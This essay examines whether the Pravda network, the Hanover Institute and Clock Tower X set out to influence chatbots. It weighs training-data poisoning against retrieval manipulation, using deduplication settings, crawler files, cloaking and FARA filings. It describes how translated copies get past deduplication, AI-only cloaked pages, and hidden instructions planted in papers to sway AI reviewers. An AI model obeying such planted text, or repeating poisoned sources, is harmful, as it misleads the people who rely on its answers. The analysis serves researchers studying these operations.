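FineWeb's method, called MinHash, also catches copies with small changes. As *FineWeb2* (2025) describes the settings that both datasets use, the software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and reduces them to 112 numbers, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. Let s be the number of five-word runs that appear in both pages, divided by the number that appear in either. The chance of a match is then

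1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Identical pages always match. Pages with s = 0.8 match about 92% of the time, and pages with s = 0.5 match about 5% of the time. A copied article with a new headline will therefore usually still be deleted, but a thoroughly rewritten one will usually be kept.

Translated copies escape deduplication because FineWeb2 looks for duplicates only within each language. Deduplication would reduce forty English copies of a Pravda article to one in each monthly crawl, but translations into forty languages could all survive. An operator who understood this would focus on translating and rewriting articles, and wouldn't expect much from adding English copies to dozens of sites. The Pravda operators did translate articles, but they also added the English copies.

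Some developers partly reverse the deletion of duplicates. *Gaperon* (2025), a French-English model, used English web data from which deduplication had removed 80%, then repeated the surviving documents in proportion to how often they had been duplicated. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese dataset, offers similar weights but caps them for very large clusters of duplicates, which it treats as a sign of spam. Copying can therefore give a text slightly more weight in some models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that only some kinds of planted text survive a later step in which developers have a model rewrite their data.

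So deduplication would defeat much of the supposed purpose of the copies, at least for training. But the operators could still have had that purpose if they didn't know how developers process data. Researchers in Washington who were studying the question didn't know in 2025, and a web company in Simferopol may not have known either.

The stronger objection is that the copies have ordinary explanations. DFRLab found that the older and newer sites run on the same publishing system, which makes it easy to publish one article on many of them. Copies also help get around sanctions. The most-cited sources in DFRLab's April 2025 count were Russian news organisations, led by TASS with 136,000 mentions. Many of them face restrictions in the EU or North America. If a government blocks RT's website, readers can still reach an RT article that has been copied to several unblocked addresses. DFRLab's *Sanctioned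 Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) still describes the network as exploiting gaps in EU enforcement.

### When the network began

The American Sunlight Project's argument from timing depends on the network having started in February 2023, but a footnote in the same report dates its founding to "early 2022", well before ChatGPT was released. The two dates probably refer to different parts of the network. The German site, pravda-de.com, was registered on 22 February 2023 and published nothing until 23 June. The early 2022 date is closer to the launch of the sites for Ukrainian towns.

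VIGINUM's account divides the 193 sites it knew of into three generations:

- 147 portals for places in Russia and Ukraine, the oldest of them from 2013;
- 41 portals for Russian speakers in Ukraine, which the operators registered between April and December 2022;
- the five Pravda sites for Western countries, which went live in 2023.

The first generation of sites looks partly commercial. DFRLab found that 14 news sites shared a Google advertising code with TigerWeb's website, which suggests that someone was earning, or hoping to earn, money from human visits. VIGINUM describes much of the content on these early sites as sports, festivals and other local news.

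Nobody designed the whole system for language models, but its operators extended it to Western countries in 2023. The war in Ukraine is a better explanation for this expansion than ChatGPT because it also explains the choice of countries. The operators had spent 2022 covering Ukrainian towns, including occupied ones, and they moved on to France, Germany, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which supported Ukraine. An interest in chatbots would not explain why they chose Polish before Japanese or Portuguese. The timing is weak evidence of such an interest, since every website launched in 2023 came after ChatGPT.

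EDMO had used the same registration dates to argue for a different purpose. It noticed that the Pravda domains had one-year registrations, long enough to cover the European elections of June 2024, except for the German domain, which had two years. One year from February 2023 would have ended before the elections, so EDMO suggested that the operators had planned around them. But EDMO was writing in April 2024, and the German registration would have looked the same by then if the operators had registered the domain for one year and routinely renewed it in February 2024.

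Later launches better support a political reading, because somebody had to decide to open each site. DFRLab found new sites for Georgia and Armenia in the months before Georgia's 2024 parliamentary election, and the US site appeared the day before the presidential election. The American Sunlight Project itself noticed that the Syrian site opened shortly after Bashar al-Assad's fall.

Surges in publishing are weaker evidence, since software that copies news will publish more when there is more news. For example, *History of the expansion of the Russian Pravda network in Spain* (2025), by the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es, reports that the network's sites for Spain and its regional languages published the most on 28 April 2025, the day of the country's blackout.

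The expansion into small languages does fit the grooming theory fairly well. In the winter of 2024–25 the operators added sites in Catalan, Galician, Basque and Welsh, and one for Māori speakers in New Zealand. Almost everyone who reads these languages also reads Spanish, French or English, so the sites would reach few new people. But a modest amount of text can make up a noticeable share of what a training corpus contains in a small language. However, the American Sunlight Project found nothing on the Basque site about Basque communities, and the operators could equally have added the sites because a client likes long lists of languages.

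### Readers who leave links

Visitor counts give every reader equal weight. A journalist who opens a page for 29 seconds to copy a quotation counts as one short visit, but the resulting article may reach a million people. ISD's study of outside links to the network found that 34 of the sites that treated Pravda articles as reliable sources had more than a million visits a month, including The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. Only 3% of the English-language pages that ISD reviewed told readers that the source belonged to a Russia-aligned operation.

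About 40% of the linking pages mentioned Russia or Ukraine in their headlines. ISD infers, plausibly, that writers find the network easily because it publishes so much on these subjects. A free English copy of a TASS report is also convenient for anyone quoting a Russian official. But ISD didn't establish how writers found the pages, and it had no comparison group of other obscure news sites. The network also has only one linking site for every several thousand articles it publishes.

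These links weaken the argument from low traffic, because they show that the network can influence people without attracting many visitors. They are weaker evidence of what the operators planned. If the operators had been building links to climb in search rankings, we might expect many to come from friendly Russian sites. But ISD classed only about 5% of the English-language sites that linked to the network as tied to the Russian state or its information operations. Most of the links seem to come from writers who didn't check their source.

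The 1,907 Wikipedia links are weaker evidence about the Western sites than their number suggests. According to DFRLab, 79% of them were on the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and the most-cited domain was crimea-news.com, which dates from 2013. The English edition had 133. Editors were mostly citing an old regional news service, often for biographies and chronologies of the war. DFRLab calls this use of the sources strategic but doesn't identify who added them. VIGINUM found one suspicious edit, in which a user added two articles from the French Pravda site to a page on a naval operation in the Red Sea, a day after the page was created. Either an operator or an enthusiastic reader could have made that edit.

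### Adding the signs together

Most of these signs have a common cause, so together they are weaker evidence than the list suggests. If somebody runs cheap copying software and rarely looks at the results, we would expect broken pages, few readers, few subscribers, heavy duplication and an enormous output. Once we know that the network is cheap and automated, each further sign of neglect adds little evidence.

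Together, the signs are good evidence against a well-funded attempt to build a loyal readership. But language models aren't the only other possible audience. The operators could also be trying to reach search engine users, writers who need a quotation, or a client who judges their work by the number of websites. Grooming could easily be one of several aims, especially after 2023, but these signs should barely change estimates of how likely that is.

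Some later writers have dropped the American Sunlight Project's caution about this. CEDMO's *Global Offensive*, a study from a Central European disinformation research hub, says previous studies "have shown" that manipulating AI is the network's primary objective.

Neglect would be stronger evidence of intent if it were selective. If the operators kept repairing whatever crawlers need but left the scrolling broken for years, carelessness would no longer explain the state of the pages. Even then, they might have been maintaining the site for Google's search crawlers rather than for crawlers that collect data for AI.

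## Evidence from features addressed to machines

Every website has parts that only software reads, but most of that software is not a language model, and web designers were accommodating search crawlers decades before ChatGPT. A feature is therefore useful evidence that a site's operators meant to influence models only if it rarely appears on sites whose operators had no such aim.

The table ranks six features by how hard they are to explain as ordinary search engine optimisation, with the easiest first.

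| Feature | What it does | Ordinary reason to have it | What would point to language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitemap | Lists a site's pages for crawlers | Search engines find new pages sooner | Almost nothing |
| Open robots.txt | Leaves crawlers free to copy the site | It is the default | Rules that admit AI crawlers but shut out search crawlers |
| Titles phrased as questions | Match what a user types | People type questions into Google too | Questions the publisher chose by testing chatbots |
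| llms.txt file | Gives language models a summary of the site and links to its main pages | A software supplier or marketing adviser provided it | Text written for this site, especially claims missing from its ordinary pages |
| Separate pages for AI systems | Sends one version to AI systems and another to browsers | Keeping bots out, or offering them a plain-text copy | Claims or instructions that only the AI version contains |
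| Hidden instructions | Put commands to a model where people won't see them | Hardly any | The instruction itself |

### Robots.txt files and sitemaps

Site owners have used robots.txt files since 1994, but crawlers can ignore them. If no rule in the file applies to a crawler, the file allows it to crawl the whole site.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) measured how many news sites disallow AI crawlers. The study used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets, to select 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, most of them in English, and checked for rules about 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

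Most of this gap arose because more reputable publishers began to shut out AI crawlers. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of them shut out at least one AI crawler, and by May 2025 nearly 60% did. The share of misinformation sites doing so rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. Some publishers evidently follow AI news closely. In July 2024, a month after press reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 reputable sites withdrew the partial access they had given it.

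A Pravda site with an open robots.txt file looks unusual compared with a newspaper but normal compared with other misinformation sites. Misinformation sites are the better comparison because the rival explanation is that the operators are propagandists who never think about models. About 91% of misinformation sites with a robots.txt file don't completely block any AI crawler. Even if every site aimed at models also left its file open, open files would be only 1.1 times as common among those sites as among misinformation sites in general.

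Rules that admit AI crawlers by name are rarer and more informative. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found five misinformation sites whose rules explicitly allowed named AI crawlers into some parts of the site and blocked them from others. Whoever wrote those rules knew about the crawlers and chose to give them partial access. A file that admitted GPTBot but blocked Google's search crawler would be much stronger evidence, since nobody who wanted search traffic would write it.

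An investigator has to check how a site responds to crawlers as well as what its robots.txt says, because many sites block crawlers without listing the block there. In one study, researchers visited sites under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Of the misinformation sites, 56 refused both, and only one of those had a matching rule in its robots.txt.

Sitemaps are even weaker evidence of intent than open robots.txt files. A sitemap, usually an XML file, helps crawlers that build an index or archive, but it probably does little for the programs that open a page when a chatbot user asks a question. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that OpenAI's program refused 98% of the XML files it was asked to read.

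### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

Common Crawl's holdings from the English-language Pravda site jumped to about 40,000 pages in the year after November 2024. DFRLab attributed the jump partly to the site's sitemap and robots.txt. The lab used the sitemap to estimate the site's total pages, and the archive's public index to count how many Common Crawl had copied.

The two files probably made copying easier, but they can't explain why it sped up. The sitemap lists pages going back to 2023, and DFRLab reports no change to either file in November 2024. DFRLab suggests that the domain had become more valuable to Common Crawl's crawler. Since Common Crawl ranks domains by their links, this would mean more sites, or better-connected ones, had begun linking to Pravda. ISD found that most of the sites linking to the network had no tie to the Russian state, so journalists and Wikipedia editors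 who never checked their source may have done more than Pravda's operators to get it into the archive.

Even if all 40,000 pages were in a single monthly release of two billion, they would make up only one page in 50,000. DFRLab calls the number "paltry" but predicts that it will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That could happen because the pages may be a large share of what exists on an obscure subject. The lab's tests of what a model had learned give mixed support for the prediction.

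In these tests, the model had to complete a known article. The lab used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has not had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. That training makes models less likely to reproduce text from their training data, and few models of this size have a public base version.

Repetition may explain why Llama reproduced RT's article on biological laboratories but nothing from "Reliable Russian News", which belongs to the Doppelgänger campaign. A model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in its training data. Common Crawl copied the RT article at least 17 times in 2023, and a popular RT story may also have been on many other websites.

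Most Pravda articles are newer than Llama 3.1's training data, so the lab would have learned nothing if the model had failed to recite one. A useful test would need a large base model with training data from 2025 or later.

None of these findings supports DFRLab's opening statement that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape models' responses. If the operators had cared only about Google, they would still have published a sitemap and left robots.txt open, other sites would still have linked to theirs, and Common Crawl would have copied the same pages.

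The audit also contains examples of text that got into a model without anyone needing to aim it there. Llama recited most of a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about a documentary on the Iraq War. CGTN timed the release for March 2023, when President Biden was about to host a Summit for Democracy, so it presumably wanted press coverage that week. DFRLab concludes that the success of poisoning efforts varies "often by chance", which is a reason not to infer purpose from success. The lab may have had other grounds for its statement, but the earlier investigations it cites show Pravda articles reaching chatbots through web search, which is also evidence of effect rather than purpose.

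### Whether unreadable pages count against intent

The Chinese PR firms in the Glassbridge group used JavaScript, which kept the text of state media articles out of Common Crawl, and Llama recited none of it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites a report by the web-hosting company Vercel that most AI crawlers don't run JavaScript either.

The firms did not put the text of the state media articles directly in the page, as anyone who wanted crawlers to copy it would have done. This counts somewhat against the idea that they were trying to get state media into training data. They already had a way to publish text that crawlers could read, which they used for the press releases that advertisers paid to place on Glassbridge sites.

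The unreadable pages are not strong evidence against an attempt to influence AI systems, because the firms may not have known what the crawlers could read, or may have been interested only in retrieval. Google's search crawler does run JavaScript, so a Glassbridge article could enter Google's index and from there reach an AI-written answer. The unreadable pages therefore make a competent attempt on training data unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against a clumsy attempt or one aimed at Google.

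Most sites that publish articles put the text where crawlers can read it, so the fact that Pravda does too is almost no evidence of what its operators wanted.

### Question titles and llms.txt files

A chatbot that searches the web looks for pages that match the user's question, so a publisher that wants to be cited has a reason to put the question in the title. But a question title doesn't by itself show that the publisher was targeting chatbots, because people typed questions into Google long before ChatGPT existed, and websites have published lists of frequently asked questions for even longer. The title would be stronger evidence if the publisher had first tested chatbots to find questions whose answers it disliked.

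An llms.txt file looks more promising because it is named for its intended audience. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by Howard. The file briefly describes a site or project and links to simplified versions of its main pages, which a model can read without processing menus and advertisements.

Plenty of ordinary sites have one. Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, gathered several counts by marketing companies:

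- Rankability confirmed the file on 93 of 1,000 sites in one sample and 830 of 10,000 in another, but could not determine whether more than 40% of the sites in each had one.
- SE Ranking found it on 10.13% of nearly 300,000 domains.
- Ahrefs found it on about 38,000 of the 137,210 domains that use its analytics product, or 28%.

Ahrefs sells tools for search engine optimisation, so its customers think about search more than most site owners do. The higher figure suggests that having an llms.txt file is mainly a sign that the owner follows marketing advice. If so, the file is less useful for distinguishing sites aimed at models from sites aimed at search engines, because the owners of both would read the same advice.

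The file also seems to do very little. In May 2026, 97% of the domains with the file in the Ahrefs data recorded no requests for it. A separate test of 15 AI tools produced no requests in 45 trials, and Google says its search engine ignores the file when ranking pages. This lack of effect doesn't weaken llms.txt as evidence of intent, because people often install things hoping they will work. If anything, it makes the file harder to explain as an attempt to rank on Google.

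The greater difficulty is finding out who chose to include the file. Some publishing software creates it automatically, so it may reflect the supplier's plans rather than the site owner's. Even a file the owner wrote shows only that they wanted models to read the site, which is also what a software company wants for its user manual.

### Pages served only to AI systems

Cloaking means sending one page to a machine and a different one to a person. Spammers have used it against search engines for two decades. People who click on a search result see the version meant for them, but a chatbot user may never open the page.

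Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, looked for cloaking on 10,000 of the most popular websites. They requested each page as an ordinary Chrome browser and again under the name of an AI system, keeping everything else the same. They also repeated the Chrome requests to measure how much each page varied by itself, since advertisements and new headlines constantly change pages. A simple comparison without this step would have flagged 7.2% of sites by chance.

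A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, the name of the program that opens pages for ChatGPT users, got the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites and an altered page on 5%. The other 21% refused it, whereas someone trying to influence a chatbot would want it to read the page. Text written only for AI systems was rare.

These results also show that investigators can be misled when they impersonate a chatbot to see what a site sends it. Anthropic's real program, connecting from one of the company's published addresses, received 77% of the pages that the researchers were refused when they imitated it. Most of the refusals came from a few intermediary companies that handle traffic for many websites, so an investigator could easily mistake an intermediary's security setting for a decision by the site's owner. The method can also miss a program that doesn't use its own name. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found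 that xAI requested pages under the names of ordinary browsers.

If a difference survives these checks, its content matters most. Chen and colleagues mention 2026 reports of AI systems receiving sponsored copy, a defamatory biography and decoy pages that people would not see. All three are hard to explain as search engine optimisation, but they reflect different aims. A site owner who feeds false text to AI crawlers may only be trying to punish companies for copying the site without permission. The owner intends to affect a model but has no interest in its answers about politics.

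### Text hidden from readers

Most web pages contain text that visitors don't see, including descriptions of images for blind users and summaries for search engines. Spammers have also long hidden keywords on pages to raise their search rankings. An investigator who finds hidden text should therefore ask what it is for. A list of keywords is consistent with search engine optimisation, but a hidden command such as "recommend this product" only makes sense if the publisher expects it to reach a system that follows commands.

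Qian and colleagues cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed 15,387 cases of instructions planted for AI systems, or about one for every 78,000 addresses. Because hidden commands are so rare and have so few other uses, a single clear case can be enough to show that somebody wanted to influence a model. The other features in this section are common enough on innocent sites that finding one adds little evidence of intent.

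The best-documented cases come from academic publishing. In July 2025, 18 papers on a preprint website turned out to contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Some researchers use chatbots to write peer reviews, often against the rules, and the instructions were meant to influence those reviews. The text was typically white or microscopic, so a person reading the page would miss it, but a model given the file's text would still receive it.

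*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) sorts the hidden instructions by type. Ten manuscripts contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a longer outline for the model to follow. Seven manuscripts used exactly the same command, so their authors probably copied it from each other or from a common source.

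One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the instruction as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were breaking the rules on AI. The commentary rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests.

That objection is persuasive. An author who wants to catch reviewers pasting the paper into a chatbot only needs the chatbot to leave a recognisable mark in the review, such as an odd phrase. A demand for praise makes a poor trap, because a glowing review from a chatbot can look like one from a person who liked the paper. The defence would be more believable if the author had told the conference organisers about the trap in advance.

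But even the author who offered this defence accepted that the text was there to change what a model wrote, so the dispute is about whether the purpose was honest. Investigators are rarely in such a good position, and in the Pravda case they are far from it.

The absence of hidden text is much less informative than its presence, because a publisher can influence a model with visible text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. To an investigator, a paper rewritten this way would look like any other well-written paper.

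### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website with several of these features and a paper trail. According to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026), it published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August 2026, including 73 in two days. The reports deal with Israel, Gaza and antisemitism, have footnotes but no named authors, and mostly read like neutral research. The institute does not seem to exist as a legal entity anywhere.

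Somebody probably used AI to write the reports. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* ran 12 of them through GPTZero, an AI-text detector, which flagged all 12, 11 with high confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but a staff of unknown size would also struggle to write 354,000 words in two days without AI. As with Pravda, text this easy to produce is weak evidence of purpose.

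All but one of the 124 headlines open with a question, such as "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" People type that question into both Google and ChatGPT. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports appeared designed to reach Americans through either search engines or chatbots, and the headlines don't support a stronger conclusion.

One report, the Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), describes putting 20 questions about the Rothschild conspiracy theory to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. ChatGPT rejected the theory every time, while Reddit supported it about seven to one. This is good evidence that the writers knew people ask chatbots such questions, but only modest evidence that they aimed to influence the answers, since researchers who study chatbots run the same kind of test.

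The site's llms.txt file is more useful, mainly because of where it came from. The Guardian archived the file on 13 August and found that it was the standard file of Res, a company that sells software for getting businesses cited by ChatGPT and other chatbots. The file didn't describe the institute at all. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* treats the file's existence as evidence that the articles are written for language models, but this evidence is weak because one site in ten has such a file.

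The institute could have left the supplier's standard file in place without thinking about models. But someone had to choose the supplier, and Res advertises itself as a way to get AI citations. That choice is considerably harder to explain as ordinary search engine optimisation than the file itself. The institute later replaced the file with one written for its own site. This could reflect more care for machine readers, but the first press report about the site appeared on 14 August, so it could equally reflect a wish to remove Res's name.

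### What the filings add

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do certain kinds of work in the United States for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and disclose their contracts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), Piro, a New York media company, named its client as Havas Media Germany. That firm is part of a European advertising group and was acting for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. Piro began filing Hanover reports under this registration on 7 August, the day after the site published its first reports, by The Guardian's count. Every page of the site also has a disclosure at the bottom.

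It is therefore fairly clear who distributes the reports and for whom, though an analysis of the site's titles and files could not have established this. The site's own account has been less reliable than the filings. Its funding page once stated that the site had no external funding, and now states that this was true when written.

The filings are much less clear about what the reports are for, and on their own would suggest a video campaign. Piro's first work order, dated 30 April 2026, is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot", with more than half of the money going to producing and overseeing video. The order does not mention AI, chatbots or the Hanover Institute. Piro's *Registration Statement* (2026) lists the company's audience as the general public and its channels as short-form video platforms, social media and websites still to be determined.

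The Jerusalem Post describes a second work order, worth $100,000 and titled "Fact-Based Content Initiative". It commissions "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel for the country's foreign ministry. This seems to match Hanover much better, and the dates fit. The newspaper dates the order to 20 July, less than three weeks before the reports began to appear. 404 Media puts it in June, but Piro disclosed it as an additional order on 29 July, which fits the 20 July date better. Neither account of the order mentions chatbots.

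The Jerusalem Post points out that the filings establish the value of the work orders, but don't show that anyone paid the full amount or that either order was only for Hanover. Some press coverage has gone beyond this evidence in linking the money to the fake think tank. Responsible Statecraft's article about the think tank, for example, reports that Piro received $900,000 from the Israeli government for its work.

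The link to AI comes from the people Piro hired. On 22 July Hai Tran, the founder of Res, a company that sells AI citations, registered as a subcontractor to Piro on the Israeli account, with the title "Digital Strategist" and a flat fee of $50,000. The filings do not say that Tran worked on Hanover, and the llms.txt file alone would not have shown who was paying Res. Together, the filings and the file make it very likely that Tran helped to build the site as part of a job for the Israeli government. An investigator would have needed both the site and the filings to find this.

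Piro sells the same kind of service. In *Does AI tell the right story about your brand?*, Piro tells companies that more than half of buyers now begin by asking an AI system a question, and offers to shape the answer. On another page, which 404 Media quotes, Piro describes having "two audiences", the system that recommends a company and the person who believes the recommendation. Piro therefore treats influencing a model as a way to reach people, so evidence that Hanover wanted human readers would not count against an aim to influence chatbots.

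Influencing chatbots was most likely one of the site's aims, because Piro would have had little reason to bring in the founder of Res for a site meant only for people. An innocent explanation is still possible. Daniel Rosenberg, a co-founder of Piro, said the firm's job was to put "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". A firm can sell AI optimisation to one customer and ordinary publishing to another, and the contract that names chatbots belongs to Clock Tower X, a different contractor working through Havas.

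The evidence for this concerns retrieval much more than training. Res sells citations, which chatbots give when they look up pages. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a Quincy Institute researcher who has reported on the site, told The Guardian that the more worrying route was through archives such as Common Crawl. Hanover was not in Common Crawl's July release, which closed before the reports went up. Nothing in the published filings or on the site shows that its builders were trying to get it into a later release.

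## Evidence from contracts, filings and operators' statements

Unlike page features such as a sitemap, an operator's own documents can state the intended audience. A contract that promises to change chatbots' answers establishes intent, and Clock Tower X, a US firm working for the Israeli government, signed one in 2025. For the Pravda network, the nearest equivalent is a public remark by John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow whom researchers have tied to a different operation.

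### Testing an operator's own words

Contracts, filings and statements can also mislead. Before relying on one, an investigator should find out who wrote it, for whom, whether they wrote it before anyone exposed the operation, and what they stood to gain by exaggerating.

A contract shows what the contractor offered and what the client agreed to buy, but not how much either cared about each item. A talk by someone outside the operation shows much less, even if the speaker is well connected. The audience matters because a client can check an invoice against the work, while people at a conference have to take the speaker's word.

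Before an operation is exposed, its operators have little reason to write documents with investigators in mind, and they can't have taken ideas from press coverage of themselves. Afterwards, they may deny an embarrassing aim, or claim one they never had because the coverage made it sound impressive.

Contractors probably exaggerate their results more often than their aims, but they can also add a fashionable aim to a proposal and never act on it. The best way to check a stated aim is to find out whether anyone did the work.

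### What Clock Tower X promised

Clock Tower X, run by former Donald Trump campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered under FARA on 18 September 2025 and disclosed a contract worth $6 million through the end of the year. The money came through Havas, the advertising group that later hired Piro. Responsible Statecraft's first report on the deal quoted a promise to deploy "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

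"GPT" is the type of model behind ChatGPT, and "framing" is publicists' term for how they present a subject. The phrase is clumsy, but every plausible reading involves changing how chatbots describe a subject.

The contract also covered a lot of ordinary publicity. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists the monthly targets. The firm had to produce at least 100 original videos, graphics, audio clips or texts and 5,000 variants of them, with 80% tailored to young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. It also had to deliver 50 million paid ad impressions at an average price of under $2 per thousand. Other clauses provided for search engine optimisation with Market Brew software, and for pro-Israel messages on the shows and websites of Salem Media, a conservative Christian group where Parscale is also an executive.

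At $2 per thousand, 50 million impressions cost $100,000, a small part of the $1.5 million that Havas was paying each month. We can therefore infer little from the impressions target about how Parscale planned to spend most of the money.

The contract is excellent evidence that influencing models was one of the aims, but poor evidence that it was the main one. The numerical targets that reporters found in it all concern output or human audiences. *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, published by the Washington Examiner in March 2026, reports that under the contract the firm's performance was also to be measured by "sentiment movement" among the people reached. A client who cared most about chatbots would probably have asked for a count of chatbot citations.

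The contract also does well on the other tests. Clock Tower X drafted it on 27 August 2025, before there was any coverage to respond to, and people who sign FARA forms declare under penalty of perjury that the contents are true. The contract is therefore very likely genuine. Parscale may not have meant every promise in it, though, and a contractor in 2025 might well have added a line about GPT to appeal to clients.

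### What the firm built

Clock Tower X then built the websites. By March 2026 it had at least 11, each with its own name and theme. Allyvia presents the benefits of the US-Israeli alliance to Americans, Paxpoint covers Israel's peace efforts, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker.

Each site discloses in its footer that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel, as Poulson reports in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*. The firm also files its articles with the U.S. Department of Justice, whose list shows new filings about every two days in July 2026. One of the filed Paxpoint articles, Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026), argues that the Palestinian Authority still pays prisoners and summarizes its case in short bullet points. The bullet points may be meant for retrieval systems, but they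 would also help a hurried reader.

The best evidence that the promise about GPT was sincere is an experiment reported in Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (April 2026). Parscale's team worked with Market Brew, in which his firm invests, to build a simulated AI platform and test whether it drew on their sites. They concluded that AI platforms are most likely to pick up text that is well sourced, factual in tone and tightly organised. The experiment would have been of no use to someone who wanted only human readers.

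The contract had already named Market Brew, and the websites exist, which supports the account. On its own, the account would deserve some caution, because it comes from people with a service to sell and was given months after the contract became public.

The experiment also helps to indicate whether the operation targeted training data or retrieval. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade AI systems directly, but that publishers can make the systems "more likely to retrieve" their information when someone asks a question. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, published in July 2026, describes "LLM poisoning" as Parscale's explicit goal. But the phrase it quotes from the contract doesn't mention training data, and Stouffer's explanation suggests that the aim was to influence retrieval instead.

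### From $6 million to $46.5 million

The deal grew quickly, and the filings became less informative as it did.

| Filing | Amount | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6 million over four months | The whole campaign, including the promise about GPT |
| December 2025 | Total rises to $9 million | The extra $3 million is an advertising budget |
| May 2026 | Over $15 million received so far | Mostly text messaging, media placement, polling and advertising |
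| June 2026 | $31.5 million, in seven monthly payments from April to October | "Digital Advertising" |

Drop Site put the total at $46.5 million, which matches the sum of the last two rows. At publication, three of the seven monthly payments were for months still to come, so the figure is the deal's total value, not the amount already spent. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* later attributed the whole sum to the 2025 contract, which was originally worth $6 million.

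The spending records also don't support treating the full $46.5 million contract as the price of influencing chatbots, as some coverage does. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026), for example, describes the contract as paying for websites and blog posts aimed at chatbots. The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026) traced $13 million that Clock Tower X had passed on to other firms. About $6 million went to SparkFire Technologies, which uses AI to hold text-message conversations with Americans, and just under $5 million went to a political strategist's firm for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. A Salem subsidiary received over $500,000 for adverts, and the software developer Three Tech received close to $500,000.

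SparkFire's product is a chatbot designed to persuade people, so paying for it is not evidence of an attempt to influence ChatGPT. An investigator who searched the accounts for "AI" could easily assume that it was.

SparkFire's messages also frequently link to Parscale's websites, so the firm wanted chatbots to use the pages and people in the texting campaign to read them, even if few people did. Drop Site goes too far when it argues that the key intended audience is "not even humans", partly because most of the sites average only a few hundred unique visitors a month.

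The June 2026 filing covers the most money but gives the least information. In it, Clock Tower X (2026) describes its task as supporting a national campaign "to combat anti-Semitism" and does not mention AI. Parscale signed this filing under penalty of perjury too. An investigator who had only this filing would not learn of any interest in chatbots, or that the sites had published hundreds of pages of articles in the first weeks of the war in Iran, many of them defending the war. Leaving an aim out of a filing is weak evidence that the operator doesn't have it, and a contract's list of tasks is a better guide to intent than the official statement of purpose.

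### Parscale's defence

Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search results and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The newspaper described this as "manipulate". In the passages it quotes, Parscale denied running a "foreign influence campaign" and called it "ethical and critical" to ensure that search and AI systems represent accurate information. He also said his filings had already disclosed everything the newspaper asked about.

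The contract was already public by then, so the confirmation adds only a little evidence of intent. It does rule out the possibility that the line about GPT was a forgotten leftover from a sales pitch.

His point about disclosure is a fair answer to the accusation that the firm hid its client from the US government, but the disclosure is less help to people who read a chatbot's answer. As The Intercept points out, they would have to ask for the sources, click through to the site and scroll to the bottom to learn who had paid for it. When Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, the answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, but those from Perplexity and Copilot did not.

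### Whether chatbots used the sites

In March 2026, about six months after Clock Tower X registered, the Washington Examiner tried and failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to cite the sites. In April, Axios asked ChatGPT a question about Israel and Hamas that used language from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were already using the sites' information, but declined to provide data.

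Drop Site had more success in July, when it asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether it is beneficial for the United States to enhance military cooperation with Israel. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's sites. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), which summarises the same investigation, reports that Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity all used sites from the network to answer another question, about technological cooperation.

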